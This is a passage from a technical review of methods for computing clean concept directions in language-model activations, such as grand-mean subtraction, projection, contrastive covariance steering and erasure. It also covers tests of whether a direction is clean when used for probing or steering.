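The most direct comparison of control sets comes from *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*. For each concept, such as "group" or "metric space", Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote up to 90 texts. The prompts crossed five areas of mathematics with three levels of difficulty and three kinds of text: textbook explanations, competition solutions and tutorials. The paper then computed a direction for each of 136 concepts in five ways:

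- It subtracted the mean over texts on history, biology, cooking, law and music.
- It subtracted the mean over texts on generic mathematics.
- It subtracted generic mathematics and then projected out a "mathematics" direction, which is the mean for generic mathematics minus the mean for the non-mathematical texts.
- It subtracted generic mathematics and then removed the ten directions along which the texts varied most.
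- It subtracted the grand mean over all the concepts.

The table gives the results for R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last two columns are AUCs, which measure how often one kind of item scores above another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first AUC compares texts about a concept with texts about other concepts. The second tests whether texts about a concept score higher on its parent than on an unrelated concept.

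| Construction | Mean cosine between concepts | AUC, own texts against others | AUC, parent against unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mathematical texts subtracted | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Generic mathematics subtracted | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| "Mathematics" also projected out | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Ten main directions also removed | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Grand mean subtracted | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

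Non-mathematical texts are too broad a control set, like general text in the football example. The directions computed with them had a cosine of 0.71 to 0.74 with the "mathematics" direction, so about half their squared length represented mathematics.

The generic mathematics control set shares the subject, but subtracting its mean did much worse than subtracting the grand mean in all four models tested. In the larger R1-Qwen-32B, matching the subject did not improve the recognition of parents. The AUC was 0.62 with either single control set and 0.91 with the grand mean. In the other two models, the AUC rose from 0.67 and 0.73 with generic mathematics to 0.90 with the grand mean.

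The mean cosine of 0.00 follows from subtracting the grand mean, so it is not evidence for using the grand mean. By Abrahao's formula, 136 centred vectors of equal length have an average cosine of about −0.007 whatever the data. The AUCs are better evidence because the paper recomputed each concept's direction without the text being scored, so random activations would have given an AUC near 0.5 for telling a concept's texts from others. The parent scores need some caution because parents are also closer in subject to the concept than the unrelated concepts are.

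#### What generic mathematics left behind

The directions had a mean cosine of 0.73, so they had a large part in common. If all have equal lengths and each consists of one shared part and a perpendicular part of its own, the shared part makes up 73% of the squared length and is about 1.6 times as long as the part that distinguishes the concept.

Steering gives a good indication of what this shared part was. The paper added the "ring" direction, computed against generic mathematics, while R1-Qwen-7B explained why every nonzero quaternion has an inverse. A ring is a set with addition and multiplication, and the quaternions are an example. When the added direction was 1.3 times the length of a typical activation, the output was mostly "So", "Let", "Then" and "Therefore". With directions of this kind at this strength, 94% of the words were connectives.

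Random directions and the "mathematics" direction did not produce this pattern, although any direction makes a model incoherent if it is strong enough. In the same explanation, a random direction instead produced repetitions of "reciprocal" and stray brackets. Applying the Jacobian lens to the shared part also revealed connectives, including "Moreover", "Thus" and "Hence". The shared part therefore seems to encode the style of a mathematical derivation.

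Using control texts on the same subject was not enough because the texts about specific concepts evidently had more of the derivation style than the generic ones, so subtraction did not cancel it. The texts for the 136 concepts all came from the same model and the same mixture of prompts, so their average contains the typical amount of this style, even though nobody had listed it as a confound.

If ChatGPT wrote the sports stories and the control stories came from published novels, the difference between the two means would include ChatGPT's style as well as sports. A better control set would be stories about other subjects that ChatGPT wrote from the same prompt.

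#### Effects on steering

Subtracting the grand mean also made steering more specific. For twelve pairs of parent and child concepts, the paper added the parent's direction while the model wrote about the child. It then measured how far the finished text pointed along each concept's direction, in standard deviations of the unsteered results.

| Model and control set | Change in parent | Change in child |
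|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B, generic mathematics | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| R1-Qwen-32B, grand mean | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, generic mathematics | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, grand mean | +0.05 | −0.07 |

The directions computed against generic mathematics raised both concepts by similar amounts, as expected if most of their effect came from the shared style. Those computed against the grand mean had almost no effect on the child, or a negative one, but they also had a smaller effect on the parent, especially in the smaller model.

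On questions with no advanced mathematics, such as how many seconds are in a week, subtracting the grand mean worked better than subtracting the generic mathematics mean in both models. In R1-Qwen-32B, steering moved 91% of 53 concepts the right way with the grand mean and 79% with the generic mathematics mean. In R1-Qwen-7B, the figures were 68% and 55%.

These measurements use the concept directions themselves, so they could improve without any visible change in the text. The grand mean gave better directions for measuring mathematical concepts, but a comparison of the steered and unsteered texts by another language model did not show that adding a concept's direction put more of the concept into the text, whichever control set the paper used.

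### How many other concepts to include

A grand mean over 136 or 171 concepts takes a lot of data, and a much smaller set may be enough. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested different numbers of other concepts on AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as fishing or dog training. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score combined the three ratings.

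The researchers tested 20 concepts, adding 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 other concepts to the comparison set. They drew these at random from a separate pool of 470 and repeated each draw five times. With 0 added, the comparison set contained only AxBench's shared texts that lack the concepts. Adding 5 to 10 concepts brought most of the improvement. The average score was nearly the same with 10 (0.811) as with 20 (0.814), and it declined with 50.

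This result does not show how many concepts a grand mean needs, because the method uses the other concepts twice. It first subtracts the grand mean, then keeps only the part of the resulting vector that lies along directions in which the target's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. Either step could have caused the improvement or the decline.

The researchers attribute the decline to noise or to concepts that resemble the target. It seems more likely to come from the second step, since adding unrelated concepts to a grand mean should only dilute the small amount of each that is subtracted. Testing the grand mean alone at each control set size would show which step causes the decline.

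A separate experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of the grand mean by comparing directions computed against a single reference set and against the grand mean, each with and without the second step. In all three models, the grand mean gave higher scores than the single reference set. The second step raised scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points for the single-set direction, but only by 0.17 to 0.19 for the grand-mean direction. In the main tests, the full method beat the single reference set by 0.36 to 0.47 points. If both experiments used the same settings, the grand mean alone raised scores by roughly 0.17 to 0.30 points.

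Several related control sets therefore work better than one, both for steering towards everyday topics and for measuring mathematical concepts. But adding more concepts does not by itself correct for unbalanced examples. In the same paper's experiment with skewed topics, the grand-mean direction pointed mostly along the unwanted topic.

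## Subtracting a mean compared with projecting a direction out

If a feature vector v still has a component along an unwanted topic's direction after subtraction, a researcher who knows that direction can project it out. For a topic direction u of length 1, this leaves v − (v·u)u, which has no component along u.

A researcher can subtract a mean without knowing what the confound is, as long as the control texts share it. For example, subtracting the grand mean of the mathematical concepts removed a derivation style that nobody had listed. But if the concept texts and the control texts contain different amounts of the confound, the difference stays in the vector. Projection removes the confound however much of it there is, but the researcher must first identify it and find its direction. Projection also removes whatever the wanted concept shares with the confound.

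### Two overlapping concepts

Suppose the wanted concept w and the confound u both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. After subtracting a control mean, the researcher has the vector w + k·u, where k is the residual confound. Its cosine with w is

(1 + 0.6k) / √(1 + 1.2k + k²)

Projecting u out of this vector gives w − 0.6·u for every value of k. The result has length 0.8, and its cosine with w is also 0.8.

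| Operation | Cosine with w | Cosine with the part of w perpendicular to u | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, residual 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Subtraction, residual 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Subtraction, residual 3 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Projection | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |

If the goal is to recover w itself, subtraction comes closer than projection unless the residual k is above about 2.1 or below −0.6. The negative case occurs when the control set has much more of the confound than the target set. If the goal is the part of w that is unrelated to u, projection recovers it exactly, while even flawless subtraction reaches only 0.80.

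Whether to remove the overlap depends on whether it counts as part of the concept. If w is sports and u is competition, most people would want to keep the overlap, and projecting u out would damage the sports direction. If w is necktie and u is beard, the overlap probably comes from photographs of men, and someone who wants to add only a necktie to a face should remove it. The cosine is 0.6 in both cases, so it can't be used to decide whether to remove the overlap.

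Projection also needs exactly the right direction to remove the confound completely, however much of it is present. If the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the true one, projecting it out leaves √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31 of the confound. To leave only 10%, as subtraction does when the control set has 10% less of the confound than the target set, the estimate would need a cosine of 0.995. Researchers usually estimate the confound's direction by averaging too, so the estimate can have confounds of its own. For example, a "stories" direction computed from a sample with many sports stories would contain some sport, and projecting it out would remove some of the wanted concept.

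### Removing only part of the overlap

A compromise is to remove only part of the component along u. In the example with a residual of 3, the vector has 3.6 units along u, of which 0.6 belong to w. Removing half of the component gives a cosine of 0.87 with w, which is better than subtraction alone or full projection. Removing five-sixths would recover w exactly, but the researcher would have to know how much of the component belongs to w to choose that fraction.

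Two methods for image generators use this compromise to try to erase one concept, such as an artist's style, without damaging others. *RASteer* (2026) removes a smaller fraction when the erased and retained concepts overlap a lot, because full projection drifts further from the original direction as the overlap grows. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reduces the weight of the directions meant to be protected instead of deleting them. Its alternative version with full projection guarantees that anything made up only of protected directions stays unchanged, but it depends on a sharp cutoff between the directions to protect and those to ignore.

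*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) varied how much of the main shared direction was removed from the vectors for four emotions, including anger, happiness and sadness, in a model that generates speech. That direction carried 61% to 64% of the four vectors' combined squared length after each was scaled to length 1. Projecting it out completely changed the cosine between "angry" and "happy" from 0.69 to −0.56. The "sad" vector had little of the shared direction and barely changed, so it served as a control for the effects of editing a vector at all. The paper concludes that removing the shared direction does not completely fix the steering.

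The new cosine of −0.56 is also weak evidence that the model treats anger and happiness as opposites. Three of the four vectors had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with the shared direction, while the cosine for "sad" had an absolute value of about 0.25. When a direction is the main component of a set of vectors, the remainders after projecting it out must sum to zero when each is weighted by how much of that direction its vector contained. With these values, the remainders of the three similar vectors have an average cosine of roughly −0.4, regardless of which emotions they represent. Subtracting a grand mean produces negative cosines in much the same way.

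Sometimes the shared component is the useful part of the vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) studied vectors averaged over a prompt and its answer. The researchers computed a separate direction from activations around the point where the model begins to carry out the wanted behaviour, then projected it out of the averaged vectors. Steering success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Someone who removed this direction because they mistook it for an artefact of the prompt format would have lost much of what made the vector work.

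A perpendicular vector does not guarantee a clean effect either. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) examined cases in which steering a model towards one behaviour also produced another. The researchers projected the second behaviour's direction out of the first behaviour's vector at every layer. The resulting vector still produced the intended behaviour, but it could also still produce the second one. Later layers may compute the second behaviour from the first, just as a model that has started to write about a match may go on to tell a story. If so, no edit to the vector can prevent this without weakening the wanted concept.

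### A planted topic

The most direct comparison of subtraction and projection is the skewed-topic experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. The paper sorts AxBench instructions into five topics by clustering their activations, then draws about 90% of the examples in one set from a single topic.

With the natural mix of topics, steering with the target mean minus the grand mean scored 0.565. The table gives the results for the skewed set.

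| Vector computed from the skewed set | Cosine with the topic direction | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Grand mean subtracted | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| Grand mean subtracted, then topic projected out | 0 | 0.583 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 0.071 | 0.543 |

A cosine of 0.849 means that the topic made up 72% of the vector's squared length. After projection, the remaining 28% steered about as well as the whole natural-mix vector, so any part of the concepts that overlapped with the topic was either small or unimportant for the score. But the researchers had planted the topic themselves and knew every example's label, information that someone with an unknown confound would lack.

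Whether this counts against subtraction depends on the topics of the other classes. If they had all drawn 90% of their examples from the same topic, the grand mean would have contained as much of that topic as the target mean, and subtraction would have removed it. The paper and its appendices do not list the other classes' topics. The high cosine suggests that those classes did not share the skew, because if they had, only a very strong interaction between concept and topic could have left so much of the topic after subtraction.

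If so, the experiment confirms what the cancellation argument predicts when the control set has too little of the confound. It doesn't show that subtraction fails with a well-matched control set. Skewing the control classes in the same way and subtracting their mean would test that, without needing a topic direction.

### Contrastive covariance steering

The method in the last row of the table removed most of the topic without topic labels. Its steps are:

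1. Average the activations over the tokens of each example, compute the mean of each class, and average these into a grand mean.
2. Subtract the grand mean from every example's activation. The target's displacement is its class mean minus the grand mean.
3. For each class, compute the scatter along every direction, which is the average squared amount of that direction in the centred examples. It equals the variance within the class plus the squared distance between the class mean and the grand mean.
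4. Score each direction by taking the target's scatter and subtracting r times the average scatter of the other classes. The number r sets how heavily to penalise directions that the other classes use.
5. Find the k perpendicular directions with the highest total score. A standard matrix calculation, an eigendecomposition, gives them without any training.
6. Project the target's displacement onto these k directions, discard the rest, and steer with the result.

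Using scatter instead of variance matters for a concept that every target example shows to the same degree. Its variance within the target class is zero, so a method based only on variance would miss it, but its scatter is large because the class mean is far from the grand mean.

A skewed topic has the same property, though, so the penalty has to outweigh it. Suppose every target example has one unit of the concept and the other examples have none. The topic appears in 90% of the target examples and 20% of the others, at a strength that gives the uncorrected vector a cosine of 0.85 with the topic. With many other classes and k = 1, the cosine with the topic becomes:

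| Penalty r | Cosine with the topic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.07 |

In this simplified case, a weak penalty removes little of the topic, while a strong one removes nearly all of it. The penalty works because only some of the other examples have the topic, so their classes have scatter along it. If none of them had the topic, the vector would keep it at any r. Subtraction needs a control set with the right average amount of the confound, whereas this method can work with the wrong average if the confound varies enough within the control classes.

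Choosing r and k also takes some information. The researchers tuned both for each concept by steering with different values and comparing a language model's ratings of the output, so the method uses feedback on which vectors work, though it needs no topic labels. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1 for every concept, the AxBench scores were 0.14 to 0.19 points lower, but this untuned version still beat all the other steering methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

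The projection made more difference to a vector computed against a single reference set than to one computed against the grand mean, so centring and projecting have partly the same effect.

A logit lens example shows what the projection can remove. For a concept about dates in computer code, the ordinary difference of means in Qwen3-8B favoured "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", which have no obvious connection with dates. With contrastive covariance steering, the top tokens were pieces of code for handling dates and times. However, asking the model to include the concept worked better than any steering method on AxBench, scoring 0.97 to 1.05 compared with 0.78 to 0.84. Contrastive covariance steering also needs enough examples of each concept to estimate the scatter reliably.

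### Projecting out neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues used both operations on their emotion vectors. They first subtracted the grand mean, then ran PCA on activations from emotionally neutral transcripts. To reduce the influence of things unrelated to emotion, they took enough components to explain 50% of the variance and projected them out of every emotion vector.

Subtracting the mean removes what the emotional stories have in common. Projecting out the neutral components addresses a different problem: activations fluctuate along these directions in text with no particular emotion, and a vector that points even slightly along a strongly fluctuating direction gives noisy readings. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the projection smoothed out some token-to-token fluctuations, but that their main findings also held without it.

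In Hollowell's replication on Gemma 2 27B, the same step removed 18% of the variance in the raw emotion vectors. If every vector lost the same share, each would have a cosine of √0.82 ≈ 0.91 with its original. Hollowell took the components from 500 neutral dialogues between a person and an AI, on the same 100 topics as the stories. The 18% could be noise, but some of it could be emotion, because even neutral dialogues vary in warmth and formality, and those directions may be part of how the model represents an emotion.

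#### A test of what the projection discards

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) compared emotion vectors with and without this step in two small Qwen2.5 models. They computed a direction for each of eight emotions from 7,417 labelled comments by subtracting the mean of the other seven. They took the neutral components from 12,810 separate comments, again using the 50% rule.

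The table compares the raw and projected vectors. The first row gives the AUC for telling each emotion from the others in new comments, averaged over all layers. The other rows use positive and negative tweets and a "valence" direction, which is the mean of the four positive emotion vectors minus the mean of the four negative ones. The steering row gives the change in the model's preference for answering "positive" over "negative" when the added vector is 5% as long as the activation.

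| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, projected | 3B, raw | 3B, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion detection (AUC) | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine of valence with a sentiment direction | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Effect of steering with valence | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| Accuracy of a trained sentiment probe | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

The projection greatly improved the individual directions. Before the projection, steering with the valence direction had less effect than steering with the strongest of 50 random directions. Afterwards, it had more effect than steering with any of them, and on tweets the valence direction came close to a direction computed from sentiment labels.

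The improvement came from removing a single direction. In the layers that Khan and colleagues used for most of their tests, one component explained more than 99% of the variance in neutral text, so the 50% rule removed only that component. A small overlap with it is therefore enough to make a vector's readings mostly noise. In the smaller model, which has 896 numbers per token, if the remaining variance were spread evenly, a vector with a cosine of only 0.1 with the component would get more than 99% of its variation on neutral text from that component.

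The trained probe did not improve because it already received a text's scores on all eight emotion directions, and a weighted sum of those scores can cancel noise that they share. A researcher who reads one score at a time cannot cancel the noise this way.

After the projection, the probe's accuracy fell by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points on tweets and 0.1 to 0.9 on film reviews, so the removed direction may have carried a little real information about sentiment. Khan and colleagues also erased the whole space of emotion directions from the larger model's activations. The model's accuracy on film reviews fell by 4.2 points when they erased the raw directions, but by only 0.3 when they erased the projected ones. However, on tweets, erasing the raw directions changed the activations about twice as much as erasing the projected ones. When they matched the size of the changes, the difference on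 film reviews shrank to about 0.2 points, so the original difference may not show that the removed direction mattered to the model.

These results favour the projection for single-direction probes and steering in these two models. They are weaker evidence about models in which many components are needed to explain 50% of the variance, because there the rule removes more directions and is more likely to remove part of an emotion.

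#### Projection without subtraction

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, describe projecting neutral components out of raw averages, with no grand mean subtracted first. They used nine stories for each of the 171 emotions and 40 neutral stories. In Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the main direction of variation among the resulting vectors still matched human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The correlation reached 0.76 in the first model and 0.83 in the second, compared with 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

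This doesn't show that the subtraction is unnecessary. PCA normally subtracts the mean of the vectors first, so it would have removed the shared part anyway when finding their main direction of variation. Without the subtraction, each emotion vector would still contain most of the common offset, because PCA on neutral text finds what varies between neutral stories, and the offset is the same in all of them. Anyone using one of these vectors as a probe should therefore subtract the grand mean as well.

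The components also need to come from the right texts. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) centres its emotion vectors, runs PCA on those vectors instead of on neutral text, and projects out the main components, treating them as differences between tasks. This is safe if the tasks account for most of the variation. In Hollowell's emotion vectors, which used the same topics for every emotion, the first component separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, so removing it would have deleted the largest difference between joy and grief.

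### Other ways of cleaning a direction

#### Training directions to be perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues adjust many concept directions together. They start with directions computed separately for the 40 labelled attributes, such as beard and necktie, in a set of celebrity photographs. They then train the directions to minimise the sum of a penalty for fitting the labelled examples poorly and a penalty that grows with the squared cosines between different directions.

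Moving both directions to separate two concepts spreads the change between them. If the directions start with a cosine of 0.6 and move apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular, each keeps a cosine of about 0.95 with its original. Projecting the first direction out of the second leaves the first unchanged and reduces the second's cosine with its original to 0.80.

With a suitable weight on the second penalty, the directions became almost perpendicular and classified the photographs about as well as before. A light penalty slightly improved the average classification, but a very heavy one made it much worse, because it is easy to make directions perpendicular if they don't have to represent the attributes. The effect also varied by attribute, with "pale skin" improving and "young" getting worse.

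In a few sample images, the adjusted "necktie" direction added mainly the necktie and largely avoided the moustache that the original direction also added. The researchers also planted a timestamp in 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to use it as a clue to hair colour. A white box often appeared with the timestamp. Removing the original timestamp direction from the network's activations slightly improved its accuracy on images with timestamps, but substantially reduced it on clean images. When they removed the adjusted direction instead, the network did well on both.

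The timestamp and the box are separate objects, so it makes sense to penalize overlap between their directions. Some of the overlap between "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" may be real, and penalizing every pair would remove it. Erogullari and colleagues therefore also offer a version that puts more weight on chosen pairs, and the researcher decides which overlaps are unwanted.

#### Sparse autoencoders

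A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a very large collection. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to clean the examples' activations before averaging them. For each latent, the method divides the difference between its average strength in the positive and negative examples by a measure of how much that strength varies within each group. It then selects the latents with the highest scores, multiplies their strengths by 10 to 100, rebuilds the activations, and computes the difference of means as usual.

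If m is the multiplier, the new vector is

original difference + (m − 1)·(part of the difference along the selected latents)

The method makes the other parts a smaller share of the vector without subtracting them or projecting them out. This helps against noise that differs from example to example, because noisy latents get low scores. It may not help against a confound that all the positive examples share. If every positive example is a story and no negative example is, a "story" latent will separate the two sets very well, and the method will amplify it.

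In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the cleaned difference of means had a success rate 2 to 16 percentage points higher than steering with the ordinary one, depending on the concept. Zhao and colleagues tested 50 prompts per concept, so the smallest gain was one extra success. They tried many combinations of multiplier and number of latents, and the best values followed no simple pattern. The method works only for models that already have a trained sparse autoencoder.

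#### Closed-form concept erasure

Some methods remove a concept from the activations themselves. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image models, cites earlier work showing that projecting out one direction often fails to remove a concept completely. This can happen when the direction comes from a classifier, because that direction may not match the difference between the two sets' means. Part of the difference then remains after the projection, and a new classifier can detect it. One remedy is to repeatedly train a classifier and project out its direction until no linear classifier can detect the concept.

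LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in one calculation. It centres and whitens the activations, projects out the concept in the whitened space, and reverses the whitening. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the concept's labels from the activations better than a classifier that always gives the same answer, at least on the data used for the calculation. LEACE also changes the activations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance.

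To remove the influence of storytelling from a sports direction, a researcher could label every text as a story or not, erase that distinction from the activations, and then compute the difference of means. Unlike subtraction, this method needs labels for the confound. It also needs a balanced sample. If most of the sports texts are stories and most of the other texts are not, the difference between stories and non-stories includes sport, and erasing it also removes part of the sports concept.

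## How to test whether a direction is clean

A researcher who has subtracted a control mean, and perhaps projected out a confound as well, still has to check the result. A direction can be "clean" in three senses:

- Geometry: it has a low cosine with the confound's direction.
- Reading: it gives a low score to texts that have the confound but not the concept.
- Steering: adding it to the activations does not put the confound into the output.

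A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose "sports" and "stories" have perpendicular directions of length 1. A match report contains 2 units of sport, and a bedtime story contains 30 units of story. A direction with 0.1 units of story for every unit of sport has a cosine of about 0.1 with the story direction. It fails as a probe, because the bedtime story scores 3.0 and the match report scores 2.0. It may still steer well. At a length of 10, it adds about 10 units of sport and 1 unit of story, which is small compared with the 30 units in the bedtime story.

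### Cosines and favoured tokens

A cosine is easy to compute but needs a baseline. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√d, which is 0.025 for GPT-2 XL. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore four times the typical size for random directions, even though it looks small.

The result also depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) finds that the vectors for the same two attributes can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. A researcher who measures a low cosine at the layer where they add the vector can therefore infer little about later layers.

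The confound may also have more than one direction. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares two ways to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant concept. On photographs labelled for blond hair, projecting out one direction for that concept scored 22.6, while retraining the classifier on images with the concept altered scored 70.6. The paper attributes the gap to image models spreading a concept over redundant directions. A vector can be perpendicular to one of these directions and still overlap with the others.

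The tokens a direction favours can reveal a confound nobody thought to measure. The change from "clenched" and "grit" to "scoreboard" and "Wembley" in ojorgensen's lists is a hint of such a confound. But a list of tokens is unlikely to reveal a confound that has no characteristic words, such as sentence length.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) suggests a way to follow up a mixed list. The researcher first names the concepts that might be involved, which for a sports vector might be "stadium" and "physical struggle". They then compute a separate direction for each concept and measure how much of each the original vector contains. Finally, they add each direction alone and see whether the model's predictions change.

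### Reading and writing directions

A poor list of tokens does not prove that a direction is contaminated, because the direction that detects a concept may differ from the one that makes the model write the concept's name. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* calls these the reading vector and the writing vector. The reading vector is the usual concept direction, with the grand mean subtracted. The writing vector is the direction that, when added at a given layer, most raises the score of the concept's name. The paper estimates it with the Jacobian lens.

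The table compares the two vectors for 48 emotions and 136 mathematical concepts. The rank columns show where the name of the emotion or concept ranks among all tokens, sorted by how much adding the reading vector raises their probability. The ranges cover two steering strengths.

| Concepts | Mean cosine, R1-Qwen-7B | Mean cosine, R1-Qwen-32B | Median rank, 7B | Median rank, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
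| Emotions | 0.06 | 0.09 | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematical, with everyday names such as "ring" | 0.03 | 0.02 | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Other mathematical | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Random directions would have cosines of about ±0.017 in the smaller model and ±0.014 in the larger one, so the mathematical reading vectors are almost perpendicular to the writing vectors. The emotion vectors are several times closer, but still far from parallel. At a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02, a reading vector has to be 50 to 100 times as long as the writing vector to have the same effect on the name, and the text becomes incoherent long before the vector reaches that length.

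Many of the mathematical names have more than one token, and for those the paper uses the first token as a stand-in. This does not explain the gap, which also appears among single-token names. Among those names, in the larger model, a concept's own writing vector was the closest of 12 to its reading vector for 78% of emotions and 28% of mathematical concepts, compared with 8% by chance.

The paper suggests, but has not tested, that a reading vector can steer a model only toward the likely next words that set the vector's source texts apart. Emotional texts differ in tone, which affects most words, while the next word in a mathematical text is often a connective such as "therefore". A sports direction might fall somewhere in between, so its token list and steering effect are poor evidence about how well it works as a probe.

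### Texts in which the concept and the confound come apart

High accuracy does not rule out a confound, as Klein's probes showed. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that accurate concept probes often rely heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept. A better test uses both texts with the concept alone and texts with the confound alone.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes some difficult examples of this kind. A language model found words that are related to a concept but also have another meaning, then wrote texts using the other meaning. For sports, a text might use "match" to mean something that lights a fire. Such a text can show whether a probe responds to sports vocabulary, but not whether it responds to storytelling.

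A direction may separate texts accurately only because they use different words, so it is worth checking how well word counts alone separate them. On the mathematical texts, word-count scores separated each concept's texts from the others with an AUC of 0.98. The concept directions reached only 0.72 to 0.79 in the middle layers when the paper used each text's last token, and 0.95 to 0.97 when it averaged over all tokens.

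Texts that clearly show one concept without the other can be hard to get. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plots training examples by their projections onto directions for warmth and sycophancy. Almost none scored as warm without also scoring as sycophantic, even after the researchers made the two directions perpendicular. The researchers think some examples designed to show one trait actually showed both. Without clear examples of warmth alone, we can't check whether a warmth direction detects it.

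### Top-scoring examples

Another common check is to search a large collection of text for the places where a direction is most active. Hollowell tested how informative these peaks are, using the emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B and 25.1 million tokens from web text and chats. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), the highest-scoring token was a number, a punctuation mark or other symbol, whitespace, or a function word such as "the". Hollowell treats 52.6% as the minimum share of misleading peaks, because some of the others may also have nothing to do with the emotion.

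The largest group, 36 vectors, peaked on digits in placeholders such as "NAME_1", which had replaced people's names in chat logs. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family had the same top token in the same document. In the 148 cases where an emotion's name appeared in one of its vector's 20 highest-scoring documents, the name was the top token only 9 times.

The vectors are still informative. Random directions peaked on such tokens 66% of the time, so much of the problem comes from looking at extremes. In 25 million tokens, one unusual activation can set the maximum, even if that kind of token has an ordinary score on average. The passages around the peaks usually did express a suitable emotion. Each emotion's stories also scored at least one standard deviation above ordinary text on that emotion's vector, though this is partly expected because the vectors came from those stories.

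A direction's highest score falling on a comma does not show that the direction represents commas. Hollowell cites earlier research in which models stored a summary of a passage's sentiment at punctuation and names. It is safer to judge a direction by its average scores over whole passages, including passages with medium and low scores, and to run random directions through the same procedure.

### Steered output

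Testing steering requires rating the output for the concept, side effects and fluency. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of its ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, so the overall score is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Wu and colleagues also choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and score the method on the other half, so this choice does not inflate the result.

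AxBench doesn't separately rate confounds. If a sports direction turned a news report into a short story about a match, the text could get full marks for sport and fluency and lose at most some marks for relevance. A test of whether the direction is clean should have a separate rating for storytelling, the confound in this example.

The test needs prompts where the confound could appear and a rater able to notice it. In the mathematical study, the researchers checked the rater by inserting real sentences about a concept into unsteered texts. On prompts without advanced mathematics, one inserted sentence that didn't name the concept moved the text's activation by 0.15 standard deviations along the concept's direction, and the rater detected it well enough to be useful. Steering moved the activation by 0.21, yet the rater found almost no difference. Without this check, the rater's insensitivity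 to subtle effects could have explained that result. On texts already about a related concept, however, the rater also missed inserted sentences unless they named the concept, so finding no difference on those texts is weak evidence that steering had no effect.

Steering can also work because the direction includes concepts correlated with the intended one. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models in two gambling tasks, using directions computed from instructions to take or avoid risks. In one task, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and more cards bring more reward and more risk. Steering changed the models' choices, but only 32% of the effect remained after the researchers projected out twelve directions for surface cues such as quantities and response format.

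Most of the loss came from the quantity cues. One instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, so the "risk" direction was largely a "large number" direction. The task could not separate the two, because taking more risk meant choosing a larger number. Directions computed from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal.

The test also has to measure the kind of output that the direction is meant to change. Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions computed from descriptions of risk-taking people changed models' answers to questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, but changed the models' choices in none of 40 when the effects were compared with those of random directions.

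### Planting a confound

Planting a confound gives a test with a known answer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* used this method and found that a grand-mean direction still pointed mostly towards an unwanted topic. To test a sports direction this way, a researcher could put rain in 90% of the sports stories and 20% of the others. If the tests don't detect rain in the resulting direction, they may miss other confounds too.

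Planting a confound is a limited check because planted confounds are usually simple. A real confound may be spread over several directions, or the model may have learned to associate it with the concept during training. Tests that detect the planted rain may therefore miss a narrative style.

### Clean geometry and unwanted behaviour

The clearest evidence that geometry is not enough to test whether a direction is clean comes from *Behavioral Couplings*. The paper trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two unrelated behaviours, mixed with ordinary web text. One character loves owls and acacia trees, and another explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training, the model showed neither behaviour unless prompted or steered.

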